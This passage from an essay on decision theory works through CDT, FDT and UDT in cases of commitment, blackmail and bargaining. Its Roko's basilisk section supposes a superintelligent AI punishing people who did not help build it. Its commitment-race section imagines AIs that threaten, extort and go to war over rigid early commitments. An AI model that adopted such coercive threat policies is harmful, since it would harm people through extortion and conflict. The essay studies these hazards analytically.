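where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is the probability that her initial beliefs give to w if she follows S, and iu(w) is how much she initially valued w. Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's theories, this one doesn't require her to have made a plan or commitment.

Meacham thinks it is often circular to ask why it is reasonable for an agent to choose by her initial beliefs instead of her present ones. If "reasonable" just means best by her present beliefs, the questioner has assumed the standard theory. He thinks we should accept cohesive decision theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. The case of Eve's apple therefore counts in its favour, but the bomb case counts against it, at least in a version that treats the agent's strategy as evidence of the predictor's forecast.

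Some defenders of FDT say instead that the agent can't be sure she is real. The first player may have forecast her choice by imagining her in detail, and the cheating she sees may be happening only in his imagination. Suppose she puts the chance of this at q. If she is imaginary, punishing him leads him to deal honestly with the real woman, who gets 2 instead of 1. If she is real, punishing him gives her 0 instead of 1. Punishing is then better when q is above one half, even under CDT, provided she cares about the real woman as much as about herself. In reply to a similar argument about blackmail, Schwarz said he is sure that he is the real version of himself. The argument also fails if the first player can forecast her choice without creating anyone who could wonder whether she is real.

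### A commitment to everything one would have committed to

Schmied's more recent *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) drops the claim that taking Left is rational. It starts from the widely accepted view that a person should bind herself before a predictor examines her, if she can. Schmied suggests that she make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do. In later situations, she checks what that commitment covers. Schmied says this gives the same advice as FDT, and describes the theory as a study of how to make our future selves act irrationally.

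In Schmied's retelling of the bomb case, the agent weeps, curses the predictor and reaches for the safe box, but takes Left because she can't betray her past self. Schmied thinks people might be capable of such loyalty, since they already get up early because they resolved to the night before. But getting up early is weak evidence that anyone could keep a resolution that meant burning to death. He presents the proposal mainly as a way to help FDT's supporters and critics understand each other, and thinks the supporters are closer to the truth.

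Schwarz agrees that a person who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself before the forecast if she can. But he says that when the time comes, she carries out her earlier plan like an automaton rather than deciding to take one box. He rejects a general commitment made without knowing which predictors one will meet, because it would do harm in cases like Newcomb's Revenge. Schmied calls his own commitment "tautologically" good, but he can guarantee this only by leaving open which acts it covers.

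### What a causal decision theorist would turn herself into

A follower of CDT also has a reason to make such a commitment, but only about forecasts not yet made. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. Even if she can bind herself at any moment of her life, she can't affect that forecast, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A causal version of cohesive decision theory gives the same advice, since it tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do.

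Suppose a second player who follows CDT can rewrite her own dispositions at noon. A first player who studies her at one o'clock will see her new dispositions, so she makes herself someone who will punish him if he cheats. Another first player studied her at eleven and will act on what he found. Nothing she does at noon can change what he found, and punishing him would only lower her payoff by 1. She therefore makes herself someone who punishes cheating only by people who studied her after noon, even if the earlier player could foresee the change. For the same reason, she makes herself return help only to people who studied her after noon.

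People on LessWrong call the agent that a follower of CDT turns herself into "Son-of-CDT". A follower of UDT would treat both men alike if their forecasts were equally good, because she regards the eleven o'clock forecast as depending on what she will do.

The follower of CDT might not be able to tell which first players studied her before noon. Suppose all forecasts are 90 per cent accurate, and that before noon she was someone who would let cheating pass. Nine in ten of the players who studied her then will cheat, so being ready to punish players in this group lowers her payoff by 0.9 on average. Being ready to punish the others raises it by 0.7. She should bind herself to punish every cheat if fewer than about 44 per cent of first players studied her before noon.

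Schmied thinks this limit hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. Most strangers probably haven't. The limit would matter for a program whose opponent had read its code before the change.

### Two disagreements

This dispute is partly about what "rational" applies to. MacAskill points out that we can evaluate acts, dispositions, rules or whole ways of making decisions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares move between these when they say that FDT agents do best. He prefers a theory he calls Global CDT, which judges each of them separately by its expected effects. Under Global CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Parfit's "rational irrationality" is a similar view, although MacAskill dislikes the phrase because the act and the disposition are different things.

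Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments that run in the opposite direction, concluding that acts are rational because the way of deliberating that leads to them is beneficial. Schmied quotes Paul Christiano as saying that much of the academic indifference to LessWrong's theories comes from disagreement about which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean.

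Global CDT and UDT agree that the second player should become someone who punishes cheats if good predictors are about to examine her, she can really change, and few people cheat regardless. They disagree about a player who has never made any such commitment and whom a good predictor has just cheated. Under global CDT, she should not punish him, but should commit to punishing future cheats if she expects to meet more predictors. Under UDT, she should punish him, provided that punishing cheats would have looked like the best policy before he moved.

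## Extortion, unfair demands and races to commit

A second player who is ready to punish cheats wants first players to give way to her threat, but other people can threaten her too. If UDT gives her a reason to punish a man who has cheated her, it may also give a blackmailer a reason to ruin people who don't pay him. A theory that supports deterrence therefore also needs a rule for responding to threats. If she gave way to every credible threat, anyone prepared to make one could take what she has, but nobody could deter a cheat if everyone ignored every threat.

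In 1984 Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. Carrying out a warning would be worse for the person warned but not for the one who gives it. A bank that tells a homeowner it will repossess her house unless she pays her mortgage is giving a warning, and she would be foolish to ignore it, because the bank has its own reasons to repossess. Carrying out a threat would be worse for both sides, as punishing is in the cheating game. Parfit thought that if people could see each other's dispositions, each of them would probably do best to keep promises and ignore threats. Such people would return help, but others' readiness to punish them would not stop them from cheating.

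### A blackmailer who predicts

*Functional Decision Theory* defends refusal with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost him and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program after starting it. He doesn't want to ruin himself, so he starts it only if he predicts she will pay. She then receives his letter.

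She should pay under CDT and EDT, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows that followers of these theories reason this way, so he can safely blackmail them. They would pay for a chance to commit in advance to refusing.

A follower of FDT considers what would happen for each output her decision function might give on receiving the letter. If it returned "pay", the blackmailer would forecast this and blackmail her, and she would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", he would forecast that and leave her alone. She therefore refuses, and if his forecasts are perfect, he never sends the letter.

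She also refuses if he is occasionally wrong. Suppose he wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs her $900 on average and paying costs her $1,000, so she refuses even after she receives the letter and knows he has misjudged her.

FDT does not imply that one should never give in to blackmail. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1 per cent, it would recommend that she pay. This limit is the sum he demands divided by the damage he threatens, so it is far stricter than the limits in the cheating game. In that game, with forecasts that are 90 per cent accurate, punishing was the better policy even if two first players in five cheated regardless. The blackmail victim should pay if just two blackmailers in a thousand sent the letter to everyone. The same calculation applies to Schwarz's example, in which someone can escape ruin for a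 dollar. If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets such a demand.

A predictor can also take money from some agents without threatening them. In another case from the same paper, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would be proof that her house is sound. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because nothing they do on reading the letter affects the termites. People who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they lose $1,000 whenever they have none.

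### Telling a deterrent from extortion

Suppose we keep the payoffs of the cheating game, but the first player is now a shopkeeper and the second is a gangster who wants protection money. If the shopkeeper pays, each gets 2. If he refuses and the gangster leaves him alone, he gets 3 and the gangster gets 1. If he refuses and the gangster burns down the shop, both get 0. A theory whose advice depends only on payoffs and forecasts must give the same advice in both games. So if UDT recommends that the customer punish a builder who cheats, it also recommends that the gangster burn down the shop if the shopkeeper refuses, provided that shopkeepers can forecast the gangster's actions as well as builders can forecast the customer's. One participant in an online discussion remarked that people call a threat deterrence when they make it themselves, and escalation or blackmail when others do.

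Most people would say that the builder owes his customer an honest bill but the shopkeeper owes the gangster nothing. Nesov, in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, considers a way to make this distinction precise. The default is roughly what would happen if the other agent did nothing. A blackmailer leaves the victim with two options that are both worse for the victim than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In trade, the options are better than the default, and the two sides disagree only about how to share the gain.

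The gangster fails this test, as he should, because the shopkeeper would have had 3 if the gangster had done nothing, and now can have only 2 or 0. But the customer who threatens to punish the first player in the cheating game also counts as a blackmailer, because without the threat he would have cheated and had 3. She passes only if the default is honest dealing, which gives him 2. The test therefore separates deterrence from extortion only after someone has decided that the first player was never entitled to the third unit.

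Readers who replied to Nesov found cases in which people disagree about the default. A man sees a child drowning and offers to pull it out for $1,000. The child would drown if he did nothing, so his offer is a trade, but most people would call it extortion because he ought to save the child anyway. When firefighters strike, the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public. Selling food is normally a trade, but some people think a seller ought to give food to buyers who are starving. Similarly, when the hitchhiker's driver asks for $100 to take a dying woman to town, his offer is a trade if strangers are allowed to drive past her and extortion if they aren't.

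These examples suggest that the default is whatever a person ought to do. This definition may match how people use the word "extortion", but it can't settle how two agents with different moral views should bargain, since each will choose the default that favours it.

Another reader proposed asking what an agent would have done if it had not expected the other party to respond to incentives. A kind person would have saved the child for nothing, so if he asks for money he is extorting it. An agent that doesn't care about children would have let the child drown, so its offer to save the child for money is a trade. This test avoids relying on morality, but it gives agents an incentive to make themselves indifferent or cruel so that their threats count as offers. The test could ignore changes made for this purpose, but it is hard to say what an agent would be like if it had never considered anyone's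 responses.

A third suggestion is to ask whether people would want to meet the other agent. People want to meet traders and avoid blackmailers. The traveller is glad that the driver stopped, even at a price of $100, and nobody is glad to get a blackmailer's letter. The suggestion works well for those two cases. In the cheating game, however, a first player would most like to meet someone who lets cheating pass, but would still rather meet someone who punishes than have nobody to deal with, if the deal is worth having.

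Nesov doubts that blackmail is a simple property of a decision problem. He suspects that a situation feels like blackmail because the mind has already worked out, by methods people don't understand, that refusing is the better policy. If he is right, most of the reasoning behind "Don't respond to blackmail" happens when people judge which situations are blackmail.

FDT doesn't need the word "extortion". An agent who follows it only has to know what the other side would do if it predicted that she would refuse. She refuses the mechanical blackmailer because he would then leave her alone, but she pays the driver because he would otherwise leave her in the desert. However, a blackmailer who wants her money has a reason to commit to ruining anyone who refuses, even if he predicts the refusal. If he has done so, refusing no longer protects her. This is the same stand-off as in the cheating game,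 where each player wants the other to adapt.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied this sort of reasoning to an agent that did not yet exist. He suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not worked to create it, since the prospect of punishment would give them a reason to help. Readers named the idea Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a look, because only people who had heard of the AI were supposed to be in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky worried that some version of the argument might work. The ban probably made the idea better known.

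The AI is like the second player in the cheating game, because it already exists by the time it can punish anyone. It could gain only from help that people gave earlier because they foresaw the punishment.

Christiano's measure of dependence, C, can be used to work out when an AI would gain from a policy of punishing people who don't help it. Here C is the increase in the probability that a person helps if the AI would really punish her for not helping. Suppose that few people help, and that the AI loses one hundredth as much by punishing someone as it would have gained from her help. Then the policy is worthwhile only if C is above about 0.01.

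People's forecasts would therefore have to depend on what the AI will actually do. They would need to distinguish an AI that will punish them from one that only seems likely to, decades before anyone has built either. Yudkowsky objected that humans can't know this about a future agent. A frightened person may still decide to help, but she is responding to an AI she imagines, and she would have helped just as much if the real one were never going to punish anyone. The real AI could benefit from her help without spending effort on punishing people who didn't help.

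A very powerful AI might need so few of its resources to punish people that even a tiny C would be enough. But C could just as easily be negative. People who expected an AI to punish them might try harder to prevent it from being built, and according to the writer Rob Bensinger, Roko had offered the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI. LessWrong users also imagined rival AIs that would work to stop the basilisk. Someone who can't tell which of these agents will exist has no more reason to obey one than another.

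Suppose, however, that people could read the AI's code. FDT's argument about the mechanical blackmailer would then apply. If a person would refuse to help no matter what she forecast, an AI that followed UDT would not adopt a policy of punishing her, because it would gain nothing by it. The threat is worth making only to people who would give in, so a policy of refusing removes the incentive to make it, as long as the AI's policy depends on whether people would refuse.

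Yudkowsky also argued that a friendly AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment once it existed. This argument would reassure a follower of CDT, but a follower of UDT punishes cheats even when she no longer has anything to gain from it. His point about people's lack of knowledge matters more because it applies under both theories.

### Refusing just often enough

An agent that always refuses does badly when the other side will not back down, or sincerely believes that its demand is fair. Yudkowsky proposed a milder rule, which he explained in a work of fiction using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10. The other can accept or refuse, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. According to backward induction, she should accept even $1, since that is better than nothing, so a proposer who foresees this will keep $9.

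Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair. She could refuse any offer below $5, and a proposer who predicted this would offer $5. But someone who sincerely believed he deserved $6 would never reach an agreement with her. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts his demand for $6 with probability just under 5/6. He then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by asking for more. In general, she accepts a demand for d dollars, where d is more than 5, with probability just under 5/d.

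| Proposer's demand | Chance that she accepts | His average | Her average | Average loss to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | just under 5/6 | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | just under 5/7 | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | just under 5/9 | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The averages in the table ignore the small reduction that makes overcharging slightly worse than asking for $5. A $9 demand fails four times in nine, which destroys an average of $4.44 of the $10. She bears almost all of this loss, since she averages 56 cents instead of $5 while he still averages nearly $5. She could get $1 by always accepting, but proposers who knew that would all demand $9.

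Other rules also remove the incentive to demand more than a fair share. One reader independently suggested that the responder accept with a probability equal to the share offered, so she would accept $4 out of $10 with 40% probability. The proposer still does best by offering half, but the responder refuses far more often than she needs to. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts as often as she can without rewarding an unfair demand.

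The rule also applies to threats that would hurt the person making them. Let f be what he would get from a fair outcome, g what he gets if she gives way, and l what he loses if she refuses. He gains nothing from the threat if she gives way with a probability below

(f + l) / (g + l).

In one version of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2. If one driver commits to driving straight on, the other should swerve with a probability just below 102/105, or about 97 per cent. The committed driver then averages slightly less than the 2 from the coin toss, and the other averages about −4, compared with −100 for never swerving.

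In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer would gain $1,000 from a payment and lose $1,000,000 from publication, and the fair outcome gives him nothing. Under the formula, if he can forecast the victim's chance of paying, she can pay slightly less than 99.9 per cent of the time and still make blackmail unprofitable for him. But if he would lose nothing from publication, any chance of payment would make blackmail worthwhile, so she would have to refuse every time. She would also have to refuse every threat from someone whose payoffs she doesn't know.

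In the cheating game, f is 2, g is 3 and l is 0, so under the rule she lets a cheat pass with probability just under two thirds. She therefore punishes slightly more than one cheat in three, as before. Against someone who cheats anyway, she averages about 0.67, compared with 0 if she always punished.

### Why Yudkowsky says this is not retaliation

In Yudkowsky's story, children practise the rule by dividing sweets. A child whose offer fails knows that nobody is punishing him, because the other child has only rolled a die and followed a rule that both know. He may have made an honest mistake. The refusal is meant only to ensure that he can't do better by exaggerating what he thinks is fair, not to hurt him as much as he tried to take or to destroy everything he hoped to get.

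This distinguishes the rule from revenge, but it is still retaliation in the sense decision theorists have discussed. When the die roll requires her to refuse $4, the proposer has already made his demand, and she gives up $4 to deprive him of $6. A causal decision theorist would take the money, as MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires. Yudkowsky's rule makes the sacrifice smaller and less frequent and removes the anger, but it still requires her to give up money to follow a policy after the other side has moved.

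It also works only if the demand is final. If a proposer asks for $9, which she accepts just under five times in nine, and then asks for $5 whenever she refuses, he averages about $7.20. She could decide to refuse all later offers, but he might have a good reason for improving his offer, such as learning something about what the goods are worth. She would have to choose her chances of refusing with the whole negotiation in mind, and nobody in the discussion offered a general way to do so.

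The rule also takes the fair share as given, which brings back the problem of the default. One reader imagined a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each able to burn his silk. If each highwayman's fair share were half of the silk the merchant still had, he would have an eighth left after meeting three. He would do better to say that their fair share is nothing, but the highwaymen might not agree.

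### Commitment races

An agent that expects others to adapt to its commitments has a reason to make them early. In a post that began a long argument on LessWrong, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned that the results can be disastrous when "consequentialists" commit themselves too soon. By this he means agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat. Each wants to commit before the other does.

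An agent that learns of another's commitment must decide how to respond to it, so each agent wants to commit before learning what the other has done, even if the other committed earlier in time. It may therefore avoid thinking too hard about the other, although more thought would have led to a better commitment. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, based on whatever beliefs one has at the time.

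Suppose two players have to divide $10, and each can commit to demanding $6 before learning what the other has done. If only one commits, the other accepts $4. If neither does, they get $5 each, and if both do, they get nothing. A player does better by committing if she thinks the chance that the other has committed is below one in five. If each commits with a probability of exactly one in five, neither can gain by changing. Both then commit one time in 25, and each gets $4.80 on average. If the demand is $9 instead of $6, the probability rises to four in five, so both commit 64 per cent of the time and each gets only $1.80 on average.

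Well-meaning agents can also clash in this way. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide, early on, to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula for fair division that sometimes gives a different answer. When the AIs meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war. Schelling had already seen that two sides racing to bind themselves could end up with incompatible demands. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, adds that this can happen simply because it takes time to check what the other side has done. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of something and learn of the other's commitment too late.

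Yudkowsky replied that such races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. If somebody demands $6 of the $10, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, however early the other side committed. In the example above, a player who commits to $6 would then get just under $5 on average from an uncommitted opponent and nothing from a committed one, so the player would never gain by committing. He said he had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommended the same suspicion about commitment races.

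Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle the problem, but he was less sure about the AIs that people will build. Developers might design an AI to follow a standard decision theory, or an AI might adopt one while still immature and make bad commitments before it learned to avoid them.

Wei Dai had been thinking about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and wasn't sure that it had a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai did not know how to generalise this into a decision theory, even as informally as he had first described UDT. He thought it equally plausible that everyone would try to win the races by being as clever as possible, or that racing would mix with trade. Yudkowsky acknowledged a basic structural problem that he did not know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties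 that he thought a solution needed, and had no way to derive a solution from first principles.

DiGiovanni objected that a rule against being exploited protects an agent only if potential exploiters respond to it. An exploiter may instead reason as the agent did, conclude that compromising would reduce its bargaining power, and adopt its own rigid rule of demanding more. It may also refuse to revise its expectations about others, for fear of weakening its position. Another participant added that a player could check what share his opponent considers fair and refuse to deal with her unless it matches his own view. She would then have a reason to change her idea of fairness, just as her rule was meant to give him a reason to change his demand.

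Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent who never gives in to threats, although others may still harm it. DiGiovanni agreed, but thought the harm was the difficult part. An exploiter who carries out a costly threat need not be stupid, since committing to it may have looked profitable before the exploiter met anyone who would refuse. Yudkowsky's rule therefore works well if enough other agents respond to it. The argument for becoming an agent who responds to others is no stronger in itself than the argument for becoming one whom others respond to.

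For practical reasons, threats may still be rarer than this symmetry suggests. Kokotajlo noted that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. An agent that bullies others may also get into damaging fights or provoke its victims to unite against it. Wei Dai was less reassured, because people often give in to threats and superintelligent extortionists might demand far more than human ones can.

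### Making clashes less costly

Some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage when demands conflict, without settling what each side should demand. One is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair.

DiGiovanni gives two examples. The first is a simulated conflict, in which the two sides bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The second is a surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 as a way to deflect threats. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new goal than about what the agent really values. Extortionists then threaten the new goal. The successor gives in as often as the agent would have, so the extortionists lose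 nothing, but any threat they carry out does little real damage.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so she would never choose it. But the players can use this option if they first commit to acts and payments that depend on which token, "dare" or "swerve", each writes down. For instance, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", she concedes and he pays her 3, leaving him with 5 and her with 3.

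| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each token payoff is half the original one plus 2.5. This change preserves each player's preferences, even between gambles, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they therefore play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off. They can agree to the change even if each expects the other to swerve.

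In a second method, the players commit to replacing a harmful outcome with a harmless one and giving an outsider what they save, so the harmful choice is still just as bad for them. The outsider pays them in advance for the right to receive these savings. The method would also work in the cheating game, where the payoffs add up to 4 in every outcome except punishment. If the second player would have punished a cheat, the two could instead produce 4 units and give them all to the outsider. Each would still get 0, so the threat would deter cheating as well as before. If the outsider thought there was a one in 20 chance of punishment, the right would be worth 0.2 units to her, and each player could gain 0.1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld stipulate that the players make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by making punishment more likely.

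They tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments between the players produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. But many games have more than one safe Pareto improvement, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Allowing payments tended to make the choice harder, since payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. The players therefore face a bargaining problem again, though now over how to divide a gain.

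These methods also require commitments that others can trust. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check only afterwards. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, ask whether each agent would want to take part. They report that agents who are transparent enough to each other plausibly have an individual incentive to adopt strategies that guarantee each of them a result no worse than the trade it likes least. In the $10 example, two players who had both committed to demanding $6 would then get at least $4 each, as much as each would have got by giving way.

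Reducing the losses from a clash may encourage people to cause one. Suppose the players guarantee each other $4 after a clash. If each still commits to $6 only one time in five, their average rises from $4.80 to $4.96. But committing to $6 now never leaves a player worse off than not committing. If both therefore commit every time, each gets only the guaranteed $4, less than the $4.80 they averaged without the guarantee.

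DiGiovanni expects agents to take part only if this doesn't lead the others to demand more, and considers two ways to make that condition precise. The first requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The second requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known there would be no safeguard, meets only the first condition. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which condition agents would insist on.

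If they insist on the second, the order of commitments matters. An agent that already has a surrogate goal is worse off by its own standards when someone carries out a threat against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent that sets its demands first and leaves a successor to face the threats lacks that reason. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, but a commitment race pressures agents to make those commitments as early as they can.
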